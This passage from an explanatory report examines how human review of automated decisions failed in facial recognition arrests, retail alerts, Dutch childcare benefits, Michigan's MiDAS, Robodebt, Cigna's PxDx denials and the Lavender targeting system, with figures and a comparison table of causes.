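An officer who does not know which photograph shows the suspect cannot give the witness hints, but having that officer run the line-up does not address the suspect's resemblance to the offender. Police could choose fillers who look equally like the offender, perhaps from people with similar scores whom they have already ruled out. An innocent suspect would then stand out less, but witnesses would also find it harder to recognise a guilty one. It is safer to find other evidence first and hold a line-up only if that evidence also points to the suspect.

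Detroit has adopted a version of this rule. Fortune (2024) reports that under the settlement of Williams's lawsuit, which the ACLU announced in June 2024, police may not arrest anyone based solely on facial recognition results. Arrests based on line-ups generated from a face search are also banned. DailyAI adds that police need further evidence before putting a suspect in a line-up and must be trained in the technology's risks.

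The ban on arrests based "solely" on a match would achieve little alone. British police already say that they never act solely on a match, and Thames Valley Police said this about Choudhury's arrest because an officer had glanced at two photographs. The line-up rules are more useful because they specify a kind of confirmation that does not count. They would have ruled out the confirmation that led to Williams's arrest, but they apply only in Detroit.

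The city also agreed to pay Williams $300,000 and to audit earlier cases in which an arrest or warrant followed a lead from a face search, according to Techdirt's *Detroit Man Secures $300,000 Payout For False Facial Recognition Arrest*. The audit, which DailyAI says goes back to 2017, may matter more than the payment, because people who pleaded guilty or could not afford a lawyer may never have learned that their cases began with a face search.

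### Shoppers whom staff wrongly accused

A false facial recognition alert in a shop rarely gets anyone jailed, but there may be fewer people to correct it. After a wrongful arrest, detectives, lawyers and perhaps a judge will look at the evidence. In a shop, one employee can usually decide to ask a customer to leave, and nobody reviews that decision unless the customer complains.

In August 2026 Sainsbury's, a British supermarket chain, suspended facial recognition at a London store after staff wrongly accused a customer of shoplifting and made them leave. International Business Times UK's *Sainsbury's Facial Recognition Failure* (2026) contrasts the incident with a claimed accuracy of 99.98% and points to human error in the shop's security process.

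The meaning of the 99.98% figure, like that of the police figures, depends on what it is a percentage of. If 0.02% of alerts are wrong, about 100 of the 500,000 alerts that Facewatch sends to British retailers in a year would be wrong. If the system wrongly flags 0.02% of all customers, a shop with 5,000 visitors a day would get about one false alert a day. Neither figure would include cases where an employee receives a correct alert but approaches the wrong person.

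"Human error" is also too vague to help prevent the next case. An employee may have put an innocent person on the watchlist, as seems to have happened to Byron Long, the Cardiff customer who had paid for his cat treats. Preventing that requires evidence for each entry. If an employee accepted a false match, somebody needs to compare the two images properly. If an employee confused two customers after a correct match, staff need a way to keep track of the right person, such as a picture on a handset that they look at again before speaking.

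This explanation also lets the supplier say that its software worked and the retailer blame a member of staff for not following the procedure. But the retailer chose to make an employee with a queue of customers the last check before a customer is accused of theft. If staff regularly approach the wrong person, the retailer should count those approaches as failures of the whole system and publish them alongside the software's error rate. Sainsbury's was therefore right to suspend the system, even if the software had made no mistake.

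Shops have good reason to be cautious. If an employee spends another minute comparing the images and the alert was right, the shop risks losing some goods, but throwing out an innocent customer in front of neighbours does harm that the shop cannot easily undo. Staff who are unsure could watch the person, or serve them as usual and check the original CCTV afterwards.

The government has promised a code of practice for commercial users of facial recognition. William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police biometrics and public cameras, welcomed the code in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) but asked how anyone would enforce it. Shops have no equivalent of the inspectorate that found the faults in police searches, so a retailer's own count of people wrongly approached may be the only one.

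## Benefit, insurance and military decisions approved without real review

A shopper wrongly accused of theft can object on the spot, but people who lose a benefit or an insurance payment often get only a letter, and some have needed years to learn that software played a part in the decision. In four cases, inquiries, courts or journalists have found enough evidence to examine what the reviewers saw, how long they had, whether they could refuse and who noticed the failure. The evidence is strongest for childcare benefits in the Netherlands and unemployment insurance in Michigan, which official bodies have investigated. For the American insurer Cigna and for Lavender, an Israeli military system, the evidence comes mainly from journalists, and the company and the military dispute it.

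### Dutch officials who saw a score without reasons

The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance, up to 96% for poorer families, and works out the exact entitlement later. In 2013 the tax authorities, who run the scheme, began scoring applications with a "risk classification model". Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs how the model worked, largely from the findings of the Dutch data protection regulator and a parliamentary committee.

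The model learned from past applications that the authorities had classified as correct or incorrect. It used several dozen risk factors, each worth one or more points, and added the points into a total score. One factor was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and people without it received higher scores. A model that adds points for not being Dutch scores people by nationality, even if it treats all foreigners alike, so the government's statement to Amnesty that nationality was not a risk factor is hard to accept.

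The system approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to a civil servant, and payments to those parents stopped in the meantime. The civil servant could label a parent a fraudster but received no information about why the score was high. An official who knew that citizenship contributed to the score could have discounted it. Without that information, the official could only search the file for something wrong, and under the rules a missing signature or a late payment of the parent's own share was enough for the authorities to reclaim the entire benefit.

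The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely to face checks, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022). Because the model learned from past findings, checking these parents more often could also have made them look riskier, as in the example of the two districts.

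Officials also had a financial reason to agree with the model. The tax authorities had to show that their fraud detection recovered enough money to pay for itself, and clearing a parent brought in nothing. They skipped review for one of the harshest steps. If a parent accused of fraud owed more than €3,000, the authorities automatically added a label of "deliberate intent or gross negligence", and the parent could no longer repay in instalments.

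People could also discriminate without the model. After an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. At least 97% therefore came under suspicion only because they shared a nationality with the people in the alert. Amnesty does not attribute all the harm in the scandal to the algorithm.

Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in 2017, but the scandal reached the wider public only in 2018. In December 2020 the parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented, and the cabinet resigned the next month. The government promised at least €30,000 to each wrongly accused parent. By June 2021 about 42,000 people had come forward and 19,000 had received payments, which did not specifically compensate them for discrimination.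 The data protection regulator fined the tax authorities €2.75 million in December 2021. In May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to a headline on NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* page.

### Michigan's fraud findings, with and without an investigator

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to find fraud and set penalties. Bridge Michigan, a news site, reports that the state designed it to operate without human oversight. In one case described by Northern Express, a claimant named Martin had a part-time job that paid every two weeks and reported half of each payment as weekly income, while the employer reported the actual pay for each week. If the employer reported $300 and then $500, for example, Martin would have reported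 $400 twice. A person could have seen that the totals agreed, but MiDAS treated the mismatch as fraud. Resolving the case took a year and a half, and Martin learned the details of the accusation only at the end.

The state later reviewed all the fraud findings from this period that people had not appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives separate results for findings that the computer made alone and those it passed to an investigator.

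| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | about 34,200 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | about 9,900 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | about 44,100 | 70% |

Investigators may have prevented many wrong findings, but the table cannot show how many. If the agency referred the cases with the strongest evidence, those findings would have held up better even if the investigators had done nothing. To measure the investigators' effect, the agency would have had to send them a random sample of cases. A reversal rate of 44% is still very high for accusations that a person had supposedly examined.

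Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of the reversals in cases with staff involvement to a single practice, averaging wages over a quarter. For example, someone might earn $3,900 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, lose the job and claim benefits for the other seven weeks. Averaging spreads the wages over all 13 weeks at $300 a week, so the claimant seems to have hidden income in every week of the claim. An investigator who accepted the average would confirm the computer's mistake, however carefully they read the file.

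The state agency wrote that in most of the fraud cases it reversed, the person had been overpaid but had not meant to commit fraud. It also reversed findings based on averaged wages when the employer did not supply weekly figures, which left some cases unproven either way. The difference between an overpayment and fraud matters to the claimant because a fraud finding adds a penalty to the repayment.

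Other published error rates are higher because they cover fewer cases. The 93% quoted by the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) comes from an early review of cases that the computer had decided alone. The state auditor's 92% comes from appeals, in which only 8% of fraud findings were upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People with good evidence are more likely to appeal, so the 92% probably overstates the error rate among those who didn't.

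The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so they could not appeal in time. The agency stopped making computer-only findings in August 2015. Michigan Public (2016) reported that the agency had reviewed only some of the old findings when Sander Levin, a member of the US Congress, called for a review of them all. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes a court settlement that then made the new practices binding. The state said it was refunding more than $20.8 million, and in 2022 it agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action. Some claimants waited nearly nine years for that money.

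### Robodebt removed the check

Australia's Robodebt scheme miscalculated welfare debts with almost nobody checking them. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared welfare recipients' reported income with their annual tax records, averaging the annual figure over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in half a year and then lost their job would seem to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year, including while they were on benefits. Staff had previously treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate, but under Robodebt the recipient had to prove the debt wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

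The Australian government conceded in court in 2019 that it could not lawfully base a debt on income averaging alone. By then it had claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, and it agreed to refund or cancel these debts. Catherine Holmes, who led the official inquiry, called the scheme "crude and cruel" in the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

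Restoring a human check would have helped only if staff had been allowed to reject the averages. In Michigan, investigators worked on thousands of cases in which the agency had used similar averaging, and the findings stood until the US Department of Labor disallowed the practice.

### A doctor's signature on thousands of denials

Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") checks claims against the company's list of tests and treatments that it accepts for particular illnesses. When a doctor bills for a test that does not match the patient's diagnosis, the software flags the claim, and a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, signs the denial. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that medical directors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. According to internal documents, they denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending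 an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

300,000 claims × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

At six minutes per claim, the same work would have taken 30,000 hours. Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. But according to the documents, one medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February. Even working on nothing else for eight hours every weekday, the director would have had about ten seconds for each.

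Ten seconds may be enough for a doctor to check a diagnosis code against a coverage policy, but working out whether the policy makes sense for a particular patient takes longer. In *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by both sides, Cigna says that its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and could approve the denial if they agreed. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors saw no patient records. The EDPS uses the term "quasi-automation" for decisions in which a person mostly accepts the system's output, and recommends treating such systems as automatic.

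Cigna's refusal to pay for a $350 blood test shows what a quick comparison can miss. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had bone pain, and the test confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test.

Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. When it considered adding a nerve test to the list, it expected 17,800 more denials and savings of about $2.4 million a year, or $135 per denial. If 5% of those patients appealed and all of them won, the company would lose about $120,000 of the savings.

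Medical directors also received monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes similar pressure in a different kind of review, which began with files prepared by nurses. Debby Day, a former medical director, corrected one file that named a mother as the patient instead of her newborn. Day says managers threatened to fire her unless she reviewed cases faster. Such pressure suggests why a doctor might hesitate to slow down.

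Cigna told ProPublica that its reporting was "biased and incomplete", that the system was meant to speed up payment, and that a denial never prevents care because the patient has already had it. Alan Muney, who helped create PxDx, said the system identified claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, and that checking each one by hand would raise the cost of medicine. Muney's argument is a fair one for automating simple refusals, but it does not explain why the letters needed a doctor's signature. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admits using it to determine whether some services are medically necessary.

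Patients brought that lawsuit in California in July 2023. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) dismissed the claim for the unpaid benefits. Three patients may still argue that Cigna broke its duty to members, and two of them may also argue that it broke California's unfair competition law. The question is whether a medical director who signs denials in batches has made the medical decision that the plans promised. Courthouse News notes that a judge at this stage decides only whether a claim is plausible.

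Three other patients, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named, could not pursue those claims. Cigna's medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a special letter and that these three had received none, and they had no evidence to the contrary. The officer may well be right, but the case shows how much patients depend on the company's own records to prove which process refused a claim.

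No court had decided by late August 2026 whether the reviews were lawful. In *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides reported that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. They proposed a deadline of 29 October for the patients to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected. An earlier order had set the trial for November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

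### Twenty seconds for each target

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. The officers described software that scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war.

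According to these officers, the army checked a random sample of several hundred names, found that about 90% were correct, and then allowed staff to approve names without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, because the armed groups had no women in those roles. This check would not catch cases where the software had confused a man with someone of the same name. At 20 seconds each, reviewing all 37,000 names would take about 206 hours. If 10% were wrong, the list would include about 3,700 people by mistake, though the interviews do not establish how many of them the army attacked.

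Testing a random sample was sensible, but the result applied only to the cutoff score the army used in the test. The officers said commanders pressed them for more targets and the army accepted lower scores when it ran short. Lower scores would normally mean more mistakes, so the 90% accuracy figure might no longer have been true. Officers approving a list of names did not need to decide within seconds, unlike a Patriot crew that may have a missile heading towards it.

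The military disputes this account. In a statement The Guardian published in April 2024, it denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. If an officer approved every name, the military could truthfully say that the system did not select targets by itself, even if the approval took 20 seconds. But the two accounts contradict each other on whether the software predicted who was a militant.

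Analysts may not have followed the rule requiring independent examination, and the accounts of six anonymous officers cannot show how everyone else worked. Records of how long each approval took and what material the officer opened would help settle this, but they are secret. The people on the list could not complain because they did not know they were on it, and no appeal could undo a strike.

### Five causes of failed review

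The table compares the causes. The entries for Cigna and Lavender follow the journalists' accounts, which the company and the military dispute.

| Cause | Dutch benefits | Michigan | Cigna | Lavender | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | Officials saw a high score without reasons | Many findings relied on averaged wages | Doctors did not open patient files | Officers did not have to examine the intelligence | No reviewer in most cases |
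| No time | Unknown | Unknown | 1.2 seconds on average | About 20 seconds | No reviewer in most cases |
| No authority | Officials decided on fraud, but the intent label was automatic | No reviewer in computer-only cases | Doctors could formally refuse to sign | Officers could reject a name | No reviewer in most cases |
| Incentives to agree | Recoveries had to cover the cost of detection | The state wanted to raise revenue | Monthly scorecards, and savings for the company | Pressure for more targets | The government expected large savings |
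| No route for complaints | Authorities would not explain what was wrong | Poor notice meant missed appeals | Appeals existed, but Cigna expected few | None before a strike | Recipients had to disprove the debt |

Most of the reviewers, including the Dutch officials, Cigna's doctors and the Israeli officers, had the formal authority to say no. Authority was more clearly missing in England's 2020 school exams, in which an algorithm gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that the exam regulator's external advisers had no power to change the algorithm.

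The causes also reinforce one another, so removing one may achieve little. A Dutch official with an extra hour still would not have known why a score was high. Giving an officer 40 seconds instead of 20 would not improve the review if the officer only checks whether the target is a man. A Cigna doctor with access to every patient's file would still have had no time to read them.

Reviewers rarely exposed the failures. In the Dutch case, families, lawyers, journalists and the ombudsman pressed the authorities for years. Michigan's auditor and a member of Congress forced the state to look again, and former Cigna employees and Israeli officers spoke to journalists, mostly anonymously. An organisation that relies on its own reviewers to report a problem may wait a long time, especially if they have seen what happened to colleagues who reported one.

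### Which failures better software would have prevented

Better software would have prevented some of these errors. The Dutch authorities could have removed citizenship from the model, although other fields might have acted as proxies for it, as they did in Amsterdam. MiDAS could have compared Martin's total pay over two weeks instead of each week separately. Cigna could have added bone pain to the conditions for which it covers a vitamin D test.

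Fixing the averaging errors required better data more than a better algorithm, because no calculation can recover weekly wages from a quarterly total. The software should have requested the weekly figures or made no finding. The same applies to Robodebt, which averaged income from annual tax records.

Other failures came from decisions people made about what to do with the output. A perfectly accurate Dutch model would still have flagged parents with missing signatures, and the authorities would still have taken back all their benefits. It would not have stopped officials from searching by hand for every Ghanaian applicant. A more accurate Lavender would mark fewer of the wrong people, but the army would still have to decide who counts as a militant and how many civilians it is willing to kill in a strike. If the error rate fell from 10% to 2%, about 740 of the 37,000 names would still be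 wrong, and a 20-second check would be no better at finding them.

Another problem with Michigan's fraud findings was that fraud depends on the claimant's intent. Software can establish that someone received $400 too much, but pay records alone rarely show whether they lied or misunderstood the form. In 15% of the reversals covered by the progress report, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency changed its decision after contacting the claimant and learning something new.
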